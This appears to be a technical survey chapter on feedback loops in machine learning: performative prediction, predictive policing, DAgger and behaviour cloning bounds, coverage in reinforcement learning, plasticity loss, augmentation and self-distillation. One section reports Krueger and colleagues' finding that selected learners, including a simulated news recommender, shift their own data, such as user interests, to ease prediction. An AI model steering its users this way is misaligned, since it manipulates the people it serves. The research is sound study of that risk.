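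The regularisation penalty in Hardt's derivation weakens the feedback by dividing each round's predictions by 1 + d before they can influence the next round. Regularisation usually prevents a model from fitting the noise in a small sample, but this derivation has no such noise because it uses the exact average watch time of every video. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, the penalty raises the curvature γ from 2 to 2(1 + d) and leaves β at 2. Larger penalties speed up convergence but shrink the predictions. At d = 3, the distance to the stable point falls by more than half each round, but the stable point is only 0.08 f*.

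The penalty also leaves the model badly calibrated. When the model predicts 0.4 f*, the average watch time is 0.2 f* + 1.5 × 0.4 f* = 0.8 f*, twice the prediction. An engineer who noticed this and doubled the predictions to match the data would undo the penalty, and the divergence would start again.

Hardt's result holds however the model changes which videos people watch, provided that every kind of video still appears in the data. The condition ε < γ/β is much stricter, because under it any shift in the data counts against convergence. Hardt's result can allow such shifts because the new model can set each prediction separately, so a shift towards music videos doesn't affect the best prediction for lectures. The same shift could change the lecture predictions of a simple model that has to compromise between the two. Hardt also extends the result to linear models, but there he assumes that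 the right answer is linear.

The same update describes self-negating predictions, for which b is negative. With b = −1.5 and no penalty, the predictions swing back and forth by ever larger amounts, but a penalty of d = 1 makes the swings die out. Similar equations hold for yes-or-no outcomes if the signal and the influence add on the log-odds scale. Hardt also applies the idea to language models, with fresh human text as the stable signal. The later section on repeated training covers this case. Training a model on its own predictions can also act as regularisation, but through a separate mechanism, that of self-distillation.

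If the signal and the influence stay constant, the service can calculate both from three successive models. In the example with d = 1, the coefficients of f* were 0, 0.1 and 0.175. The second step was 0.75 times the first, so b = 0.75 × (1 + d) = 1.5. Removing the model's influence from the update leaves the signal, a f* = 0.2 f*. Hardt proposes using these numbers to jump to the stable point of the original problem. In this example, that point is the backward ranking at −0.4 f*, so the service would do better to rank videos by the recovered signal. If tastes or page layouts change between rounds, the steps also reflect those changes and the calculation no longer works.

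A service that needs only a ranking can avoid choosing a penalty by rescaling the model to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt treats the current model and the signal as vectors, measures the angle φ between them, and proves that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a + b) when b is positive. In the example, this factor is 0.88. If the initial model is unrelated to the signal, the angle starts at 90 degrees and is at most 32 degrees after ten rounds and 2.7 degrees after thirty.

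### Stable, but in the wrong order

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of items by their stable signal, though it changes the absolute numbers. He writes that if display position accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. This holds when the model has the same influence on every item, but his own formulas show that it can fail when the influence varies across items.

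When influence varies by item, each prediction converges to the item's signal divided by 1 + d − b, where b is now the influence on that item. For example, people might find a lecture mostly by searching, but watch a celebrity clip mostly when it appears on the front page. With d = 1, if the lecture has a signal of 0.3 and an influence of 0.2, its prediction settles at 0.3/1.8 ≈ 0.17. If the clip has a signal of 0.2 and an influence of 1.2, its prediction settles at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Both predictions converge, but they wrongly rank the clip above the lecture, which has the stronger signal.

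The problem would not be visible in the records, because the ranking matches what people watched. Average watch time is 0.33 for the lecture and 0.50 for the clip, exactly twice the prediction in each case. A larger penalty helps because it reduces the effect of the differences in influence. For these two items, the correct order returns once d exceeds 2.2. But for any fixed penalty, some other pair with closer signals can still be ranked in the wrong order. Estimating the influence on each item separately would recover both signals, if nothing else changed between rounds.

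Predictive policing is an older case in which records depend on a model's decisions. PredPol, a commercial system that police used in Los Angeles and other US cities, forecast crime from past incidents alone. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a simple model. Each day one officer visits one of two districts, chosen with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents, and adds any crime discovered there to the record. The crime rates never change, so strictly this loop alters only the sample, not the population.

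If the two districts have equal crime rates and one recorded incident each at the start, early luck determines the long-run share of visits to either district, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the share of visits to the second tends to 100%, though that district has only 52% of the crime. But the share approaches 100% very slowly. The ratio of the smaller record to the larger one eventually falls as the number of recorded incidents to the power −1/11, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as many incidents. Over any realistic period, the luck of the first patrols would probably matter more than the difference in crime.

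Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so they are a stable signal. If reports match the true crime rates and have half the weight in the record, the district with 47.6% of the crime receives 46.4% of the visits under Ensign and colleagues' formula. That share falls to 37.6% if reports have a tenth of the weight, and to 9.0% if they have a hundredth. Reports can therefore remove most of the distortion, but only if residents of both districts report crime equally readily. Dividing each discovered incident by the probability of the visit, as in the previous section, would remove the distortion without relying on reports, as long as both districts still receive some visits.

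### When selection favours models that change their data

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given in each round and does not look for ways to change it, which is why the coin forecast settled at 0.25 and not at the steering optimum of 0.33. But if an engineer deploys several models for a while and keeps those with the best results, this selection will tend to favour models that have made their own data easier to predict, even though nobody set that as a goal.

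Krueger and colleagues tested for this effect with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and pauses at regular intervals to compare them. It replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners' training objective covered only current loss or reward, so any tendency to sacrifice current performance for more favourable future data had to come from another part of the procedure.

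Their first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. The learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number will always be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while keeping one guess just above 0.5 and the other at zero gives about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it guesses above 0.5 to make the next round easier to predict.

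The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. But the designers told the agent to ignore future rewards, so it is supposed to defect, and cooperating counts as a failure.

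Learners trained without an outer selection step almost always passed both tests. Learners trained with population-based training often failed, mainly when the population was large and comparisons were frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that invests in its future, and frequent comparisons give the procedure more chances to copy it.

Selection over a longer period explains only some of the failures, because they also occurred when the procedure compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. Selection on current reward alone would then favour cooperators. Two control experiments support this account. In one, which isolates the effect of a longer horizon, they replaced population-based selection with an outer loop that adjusted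 the learner to raise total reward over an interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent failed by cooperating most of the time. Whenever it switched to defecting, the first defection earned a reward of 0.5 but the following ones earned −0.5, which would pull the estimate for defecting back down. In those runs, the estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07. This result needed a contrived start, with a false memory of a bad reward for defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted learner can fail, but gives little evidence of how often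 one would.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up current performance to improve its environment, the benefit goes to a competitor, the next learner placed there. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without outer selection, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of only ten learners compared after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

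The next experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' interest in the top article affects how likely they are to return, and seeing an article on a topic always increases their interest in that topic. The recommender is a small neural network that predicts clicks. Each of 20 paired trials trained 20 learners both with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

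Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed their interests faster and further. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. More accurate recommenders might change their users more for other reasons, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same accuracy. Learners under selection had caused more change above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. Selection increased drift that was already built into the simulation. The pattern depended on assuming that user types start out about equally common and that the mix of users changes faster than their interests.

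In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift under selection, and it slowed learning without selection. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the environment growing apart, so that a learner moved to a new copy meets users who need different recommendations. This is a serious limitation, since real groups of users would also grow apart under different recommenders. The method also assumes that the copies do not interact, but users in different groups may talk to one another.

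A company could create the same kind of selection without population-based training. If it gives two recommenders separate groups of users for several months and keeps the one that predicts clicks better, it favours whichever recommender made its users more predictable. Comparing both recommenders on the same fresh sample of users would reduce this advantage.

Testing whether a deployed model is changing its data requires separating the model's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a controlled experiment. For some incoming cases, the operator replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, the operator could assign "yes" to cases with a low value of some feature and "no" to those with a high value, then swap the two after a fixed number of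 cases. A statistical test then checks whether each class grows or shrinks differently in periods when the pattern predicts it correctly than in periods when the pattern predicts it wrongly. An outside trend should affect both kinds of period alike.

In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method detected influence more reliably when each pattern stayed in place for longer, and less reliably when the deployed model handled a larger share of the cases. When there was no influence, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but they set the test's significance level at 1%, which suggests that its statistical assumptions do not hold in some settings. They tested it only on artificial data and on real data sets to which they had added the feedback themselves. Using it on a live system would mean giving some people arbitrary predictions,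 which does little harm in video recommendations but is hard to justify for loans.

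## Imitation and reinforcement learning: the policy decides which situations it sees

A policy's actions determine which situations it encounters next, so it can reach situations missing from its training data even when the environment follows fixed rules. The simplest case is imitation learning, in which a policy is trained on an expert's recorded demonstrations of a task. The usual method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label.

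Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to imitate an expert, a planning program, in the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration showed what to do from that position. More demonstrations did not help, because the expert never got stuck.

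### Error rate times horizon squared

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert reaches, the policy picks a different action with average probability ε. Summed over the steps, this gives a probability of at most Tε that the policy ever departs from the expert. Until it first departs, it sees the same situations as the expert, so the error rate from the demonstrations applies. Afterwards, that rate may not hold, and the policy could incur the full loss on each of up to T steps. Its expected total loss therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Tε × T = T²ε.

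With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this bound is 10. A policy reaches it if it makes mistakes only on the first step, 10% of the time, and each of those mistakes ruins all 100 steps. If mistakes are spread evenly across the steps and the first one ruins everything after it, the expected cost is about 4.9.

A better bound uses ε, the policy's average error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. To derive the bound, compare drivers who follow the policy for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to T steps before handing over to the expert. Each driver differs from the previous one in a single decision. The policy disagrees with the expert on that decision with average probability ε, and a disagreement adds at most u, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

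With the same numbers, this bound is 0.1u. If the expert can recover from any mistake with an added loss of 5, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. But the two bounds use error rates measured in different situations, and a cloned policy that errs 0.1% of the time on the demonstrations may err far more often in the situations it reaches itself.

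### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data to reduce this second error rate:

1. The expert performs the task, and training fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The policy performs the task. Optionally, the expert still controls some of the steps, with a share that shrinks from round to round.
3. The expert labels every situation in the new recording with the action that the expert would have taken.
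4. Training fits a new policy to all the recordings so far.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Training on all the data so far keeps regret low if the loss is strongly convex. The policies' average error over the rounds, with each policy tested in the situations it leads to, then approaches the error of the best single policy on the combined data, so at least one policy has an error about that low. A score from one round applies only to the distribution in that round. This is enough for DAgger because the environment's rules stay fixed, so redeploying a policy reproduces the distribution on which it was scored.

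The guarantee is useful only if some available policy can imitate the expert in all the situations the learners visit, a condition that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also stresses. The sampling margin is large too. At 95% confidence, the general formula requires about 60,000 recordings to reduce the margin to 0.01 per step, still ten times the error rate in the example. In practice, far fewer were enough in a racing game, where Ross and colleagues added one lap per round, about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. Cloning did not improve with more of the expert's laps. In handwriting recognition, where the policy influences only one part of its input, its guess at the previous letter, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

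Human experts find this labelling hard. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy and the expert makes a physical system oscillate, so good corrections are difficult to give. Some variants let the expert decide when to take over, but long stretches of expert control can then move the system away from the situations the policy would reach. Another method, DART, adds noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries.

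### How much of the penalty is real

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of cloning's apparent disadvantage on long tasks comes from how earlier proofs counted mistakes. Their own analysis counts whole demonstrations instead of single steps, because demonstrations are independent of one another while the steps within each one are not.

The idea is easiest to see with a finite list Π of policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and that includes the expert's policy. Suppose a candidate would disagree with the expert somewhere in a share p of demonstrations. It matches all n recorded demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding up over the list shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the recordings has

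p ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The length of the task does not appear. The share p is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. The extra cost is therefore at most pT.

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, p is at most 0.0017, and the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.17. The classical argument limits the error rate per step to 0.0017 using the same data, then multiplies by 100², which gives 17. This bound is a hundred times looser because it combines two worst cases that cannot both occur. In one, the policy's mistakes fill whole demonstrations, so the error rate per step equals p. In the other, no demonstration contains more than one mistake, so the chance of any mistake is 100 times the error rate per step.

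Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound, with a constant of 8, for policies that output probabilities and are trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They also show that no method can improve on this dependence on T and n for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does.

This result depends on several assumptions. The policy must use largely the same rule at every step. If it has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the quadratic penalty returns. If the expert acts randomly, the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Most importantly, the list must include the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using a trained network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the horizon in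 a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

A human demonstrator probably does not match any setting of a network's weights exactly. When none does, the cost of the remaining mistakes can again grow with the square of the horizon. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes later proofs that errors are amplified in this case, and that the guarantee for learning from demonstrations alone must then depend on how well they cover the relevant situations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that questioning the expert has a further advantage when the expert's feedback is noisy. If each action in a demonstration has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 63% of 100-step demonstrations contain an error, whereas a question about one situation risks only one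 error.

DAgger can also help in short tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second action corrects for any first action. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the policy to match the expert exactly, which is possible when choosing a word or a button. A steering angle is continuous, and a policy that steers 10.01 degrees instead of 10 has already departed from the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system settles on its own after a disturbance and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In their worst case,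 the error grows by at least 5% per step until it reaches a ceiling. Growth of 5% per step multiplies an error by about 130 over 100 steps.

In a simplified example, a vehicle's distance x from the centre of its lane shrinks to 0.9x per step without steering, and to 0.4x when the expert applies a correction of −0.5x. In a second vehicle the steering works in reverse, so its expert applies +0.5x and also gets 0.4x. A policy that uses the second rule in the first vehicle turns x into 1.4x, and a deviation of one millimetre exceeds a metre after 21 steps. If the expert always stays exactly in the centre, both rules give zero steering, and the demonstrations cannot show which one is right. Not steering at all would be safe in this example. Simchowitz and colleagues' full construction rules out that option, because a policy that did nothing would imitate the expert poorly on the demonstrations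 themselves.

The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in all situations. Other kinds of policy can be exceptions. In a simulation of the hard case, behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. But sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable without control. If the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error.

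Better data can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies, having the policy commit to several actions at once and adding exploration to the demonstrations. Exponential error growth is a worst case, though. Foster and colleagues found no penalty for longer horizons in a walking task with continuous actions.

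### Evidence about abandoned actions

In reinforcement learning the policy learns from rewards instead of an expert's actions. Its data must have coverage, meaning that they include the situations and actions that matter for the policy being judged. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) gives a common measure, the concentrability coefficient:

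C is the largest ratio, over all situations s and actions a, between how often the policy reaches s and takes a (the numerator) and how often the data contain s and a (the denominator).

If a left turn at one junction makes up 5% of a new policy's decisions but only 0.1% of the data, C is at least 50. If the data never contain that turn, C is infinite. The weights that correct for selective collection are the same kind of ratio. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines coverability as the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve for a class of policies. Coverability describes what the environment allows, and a particular policy may still collect data with much worse coverage.

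A policy loses coverage as it improves, because it rarely tries the actions it has rejected. Many agents estimate each action's value, the total future reward they can expect after taking it, and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent has 18 possible actions and picks one at random 1% of the time. Once it stops rating an action highest in some situation, it tries that action on only about one in 1,800 visits to that situation.

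The agent's own data therefore correct overestimates much faster than underestimates. If the agent overrates an action, it chooses that action, earns less than expected and corrects the estimate. If it underrates the best action, it rarely tries that action, so the low estimate can persist, as with the greedy bandit algorithm described earlier.

Asking an expert does not always solve this. Foster and colleagues describe a task in which one situation would immediately reveal which of two policies the expert follows. Neither the expert nor a policy trained with DAgger to imitate the expert ever visits that situation. A learner that visits it deliberately needs only a few attempts to find out which policy the expert follows.

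### Learning from another agent's choices

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether it matters which agent's actions produce the training data. They paired two agents that learned to play Atari video games by estimating the value of each action. The agents' networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active agent played 200 rounds of a million steps each, and both agents trained on the same batches of this experience in the same order. The passive agent played only when the researchers evaluated it.

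Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active agent usually took and to differ more for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values. The active agent would have tried such actions and received less reward than estimated, but the passive agent could not try them.

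These agents learn partly from their own estimates of later rewards, so an early error can lead to more errors. To test whether this explains the passive agent's failure, Ostrovski and colleagues trained it on targets computed from the active agent's estimates. The passive agent stopped overestimating rewards but still learned poorly in all but the easiest games. Compounding errors therefore make the problem worse but are not its main cause.

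In another version, the researchers copied an agent partway through its training, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy started with the same skill, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy only had to predict the total rewards that the original received, which is ordinary supervised learning. Its prediction error on the data fell while its play got worse. The data contained few examples of actions that the original rarely took, and overestimating the value of a few of these actions was enough to ruin the copy's play.

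Further tests suggest that the gap between the passive and active agents comes from limited data combined with a flexible network. The gap shrank when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself made little difference, because it did not add new actions to the data. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. In small control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. When the two agents shared every layer except the last, the passive agent did as well as the active one. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) adds that the passive network's representation has a lower rank, meaning that it uses fewer independent features. This suggests that the network's inductive bias determines the values that the data do not, often badly.

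The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that interaction acts as a regulariser, and conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. The conjecture goes beyond their evidence, which comes from value-estimating agents in games and small control tasks. Earlier researchers had trained strong Atari agents on a complete record of 200 million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the size of that data set, since their own agents sampled from only the latest million steps. A larger memory helped their passive agent, but mostly by delaying its decline.

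### When the network stops learning from new data

An agent that collects useful data may still be unable to learn from them. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

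They then examined a less extreme case, an agent that performed poorly because it updated its network nine times per step. A new agent with fresh weights started from the data this agent had collected and learned quickly. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, and the problem was the old network. The new agent also collected its own data, so this result does not contradict the tandem experiments.

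Nikishin and colleagues propose resetting some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the stored data. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised a typical score from 501 to 656. Resetting regularises the network by discarding solutions that fit the early data too closely. Penalising large weights did not fix this overfitting in their tests.

Loss of plasticity is the broader name for a network's declining ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, which concerns performance on old data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The floor's friction stayed constant, so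 any change in the data came from the agent's own behaviour. Most of the network's units had become inactive. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units and slightly penalising large weights largely prevented the collapse.

This can happen without a feedback loop. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on a long series of unrelated image-classification tasks of equal difficulty. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a linear model.

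Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) separates the inability to fit new data from the inability to generalise from them, and reports that raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise cause is unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to derive two causal mechanisms and proposes reweighting the training samples. But Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that nobody has clearly identified the causes. They find that the amount of randomness in a PPO policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses, so exploration matters for plasticity as well as coverage.

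In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. The noise could preserve plasticity in easier settings, as a regulariser would, but could speed up its loss in harder ones. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, the main cause of failure was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

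## Data augmentation and a model's own labels as regularisation

The noise that Bordne and Biedenkapp added to a policy's observations is a simple form of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of real examples. Augmentation and labelling by the model itself both enlarge a data set without new observations of the world. They can still improve generalisation because they act as regularisation, changing which solution training reaches.

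### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Take a linear model, which predicts w·x, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. At each training step, add independent random noise n to the features, with mean zero and variance s² for each feature. The squared error on an example with label y becomes

(w·x + w·n − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·n) + (w·n)².

Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The last term averages to s²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, because the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the others. So

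average error with noise = error without noise + s²‖w‖².

On average, training a linear model on noisy inputs is the same as ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. If every x is 1 or −1 and y is always 2x, the best weight without noise is 2. With noise of variance s² = 0.25, training minimises (w − 2)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 1.6.

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to any random augmentation that leaves each input unchanged on average. Masking, for example, sets each feature to zero with probability β and divides the surviving features by 1 − β to preserve the average. The resulting penalty multiplies each squared weight by β/(1 − β) times the mean square of the corresponding feature, so weights on features with large values are penalised more heavily.

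Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. Adding a penalty of p times a feature's squared weight shrinks that weight to v/(v + p) of its unpenalised value, where v is the feature's variance. Noise with variance s² = 1 gives p = 1 for both features, so the first keeps 99% of its weight and the second keeps 50%. Masking each feature a fifth of the time gives penalties of 25 and 0.25, so both keep 80%.

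A dataset's spectrum is the set of its variances along independent directions. Lin and colleagues show that training on augmented data is approximately ridge regression on data with an altered spectrum. Adding noise preserves the differences between the variances, so the model relies mostly on the high-variance directions, whereas masking makes training proceed roughly as if all the variances were equal.

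Random augmentation reduces variance but can increase bias, so it can help or harm depending on the source of the model's error. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of a particular training sample, and bias is the error that remains on average over many samples. With fewer features than examples, the extra bias is usually manageable. With many more features than examples, a linear model may rely on the directions in which the data vary most to find the signal, and masking features at random removes that advantage.

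An augmentation does worse if it masks the features that carry the signal more often than the irrelevant ones. Lin and colleagues' upper limit on the bias then rises to the error of a model that always predicts zero. In simulations with 128 features, they masked the irrelevant features 20% of the time and varied the rate for the one useful feature. Almost all of the change in error came from bias.

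Errors introduced by augmentation affect classification less than numerical prediction. Suppose an augmentation doubles every input during training but leaves the labels alone. The learned weights are then half the right size, which halves the numerical predictions on ordinary inputs. But a classifier that uses only the prediction's sign gives the same answers as before.

When many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, even very weak augmentation can change which one a model learns. Suppose a linear model's only training example has features 10 and 1 and label 11. Very weak noise selects the exact fit with the smallest squared weights, about 1.089 and 0.109, so the first feature supplies 99% of the prediction. Very weak masking selects weights of 0.55 and 5.5, so each feature supplies half. On a new example with features 10 and 2, the two models predict 11.1 and 16.5. Lin and colleagues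 derive the general rule for augmentation whose strength approaches zero, and their experiments confirm that very weak augmentation can give a different result from no augmentation.

These results assume that training alters the examples afresh each time it uses them. An engineer might instead prepare a fixed number of versions of each example in advance. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, the error of a model with 128 weights and no augmentation peaked at about 128 examples, where the model had just enough weights to fit the noise exactly. With k prepared versions of each example, the peak moved to about 128/k examples, so preparing two versions of each of 64 examples could make the model worse. The peak almost disappeared when k exceeded eight, and there was no peak when the examples were altered afresh.

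### When a transformation preserves the label

An engineer who adds mirrored photographs of cats, still labelled "cat", is giving the model outside information, namely that mirroring a picture doesn't change its label. This reduces error through averaging. Suppose a linear model has one feature for the left half of a picture and one for the right, and the two are uncorrelated with equal variance. Adding a mirrored copy of every example, with the same label, makes training give both features the same weight, which is roughly the average of the two weights it would otherwise have found. If the errors in the two separate weights are independent and each has a variance of 1, the error in the shared weight has a variance of 0.5.

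But suppose the two halves matter differently, with true weights of 3 and 1. The shared weight then centres on 2, which adds a squared error of 1 to each weight. The augmented model's total error is 1.5 per weight, compared with 1 for the unaugmented model. With 100 times as many examples, the gap widens: the unaugmented model's error falls to 0.01 per weight, but the augmented model's falls only to 1.005. The added error of 1 remains because every augmented example repeats the false assumption that the two halves matter equally.

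It is easy to choose a transformation that makes the original label wrong. A mirrored "b" is a "d", and a mirrored photograph of a road that bends left needs the steering label for a right bend. Even a correct symmetry doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lin and colleagues show that linear models with many more features than examples can generalise poorly when trained with augmentation that uses correct symmetries. The earlier conclusion they discuss, that it always helps by reducing variance, came mainly from models with fewer weights than examples.

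In reinforcement learning, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus applied this approach in 2020 in a method called DrQ. It shifts each camera image by a few pixels, which should not change the best action, and averages value estimates over the shifted copies. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, this turned an algorithm that had learned poorly from images into one of the best available at the time. The following year, a successor, DrQ-v2, learned directly from images to make a simulated humanoid walk. The shifts reduce overfitting to the exact pixels, but they do not add coverage, because a shifted image still shows only the result of the action the policy took.

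### Repeated training on a model's own predictions

DrQ computes its training targets partly from the network's own value estimates. In self-distillation, a new model of the same kind trains on the same inputs as the old one, and the old model's predictions can replace the labels entirely. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) uses kernel regression to explain why this can help. Kernel regression fits flexible curves to data while penalising features such as roughness.

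Kernel regression in effect splits the list of training labels into independent patterns, each with a strength v. If the penalty is on roughness, v is high for smooth patterns and low for jagged ones. With a penalty of size c, the fitted predictions keep a share v/(v + c) of each pattern, the same formula as for the weights above. If a new model trains on those predictions with the same penalty, it keeps the same share of what remains of each pattern. After t fits, including the original one, the remaining share is (v/(v + c))ᵗ.

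Take c = 1 and two patterns with strengths of 9 and 1. The first fit keeps 0.9 of the smooth pattern and 0.5 of the jagged one, and after three fits 0.73 and 0.125 remain. To see the effect on error, suppose the truth is a smooth pattern of size 2 with no jagged component, and the labels add noise of variance 1 to both patterns. The expected squared error is then

4(1 − smooth share)² + (smooth share)² + (jagged share)²,

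where the first term is the lost signal and the other two are the noise that remains.

| Number of fits | Smooth share | Jagged share | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.16 |

The first few rounds remove more noise than signal. Later rounds mostly remove signal, and by the sixth fit the model is worse than the original. A larger penalty in a single fit can't match the best result here, because repeated fitting separates the two patterns more sharply. The best single penalty is about 3, which gives an error of 0.875.

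The improvement requires the right inductive bias but no new information about the task. If the true pattern were the jagged one, the error would rise from 2.06 after one fit to 3.61 after three.

Mobahi and colleagues' own penalty, c, changes from round to round. They choose the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the current labels is at most ε, and this determines c. The labels shrink each round while ε stays the same, so c has to grow. With one pattern of size 1 and ε = 0.04 (a root-mean-square error of 0.2), each fit subtracts 0.2. The first four fits predict 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the penalty grows from a quarter of v in the first to v in the fourth. The fifth fit predicts zero, because zero is now within the permitted error. With a fixed penalty, the predictions would shrink towards zero but never reach it.

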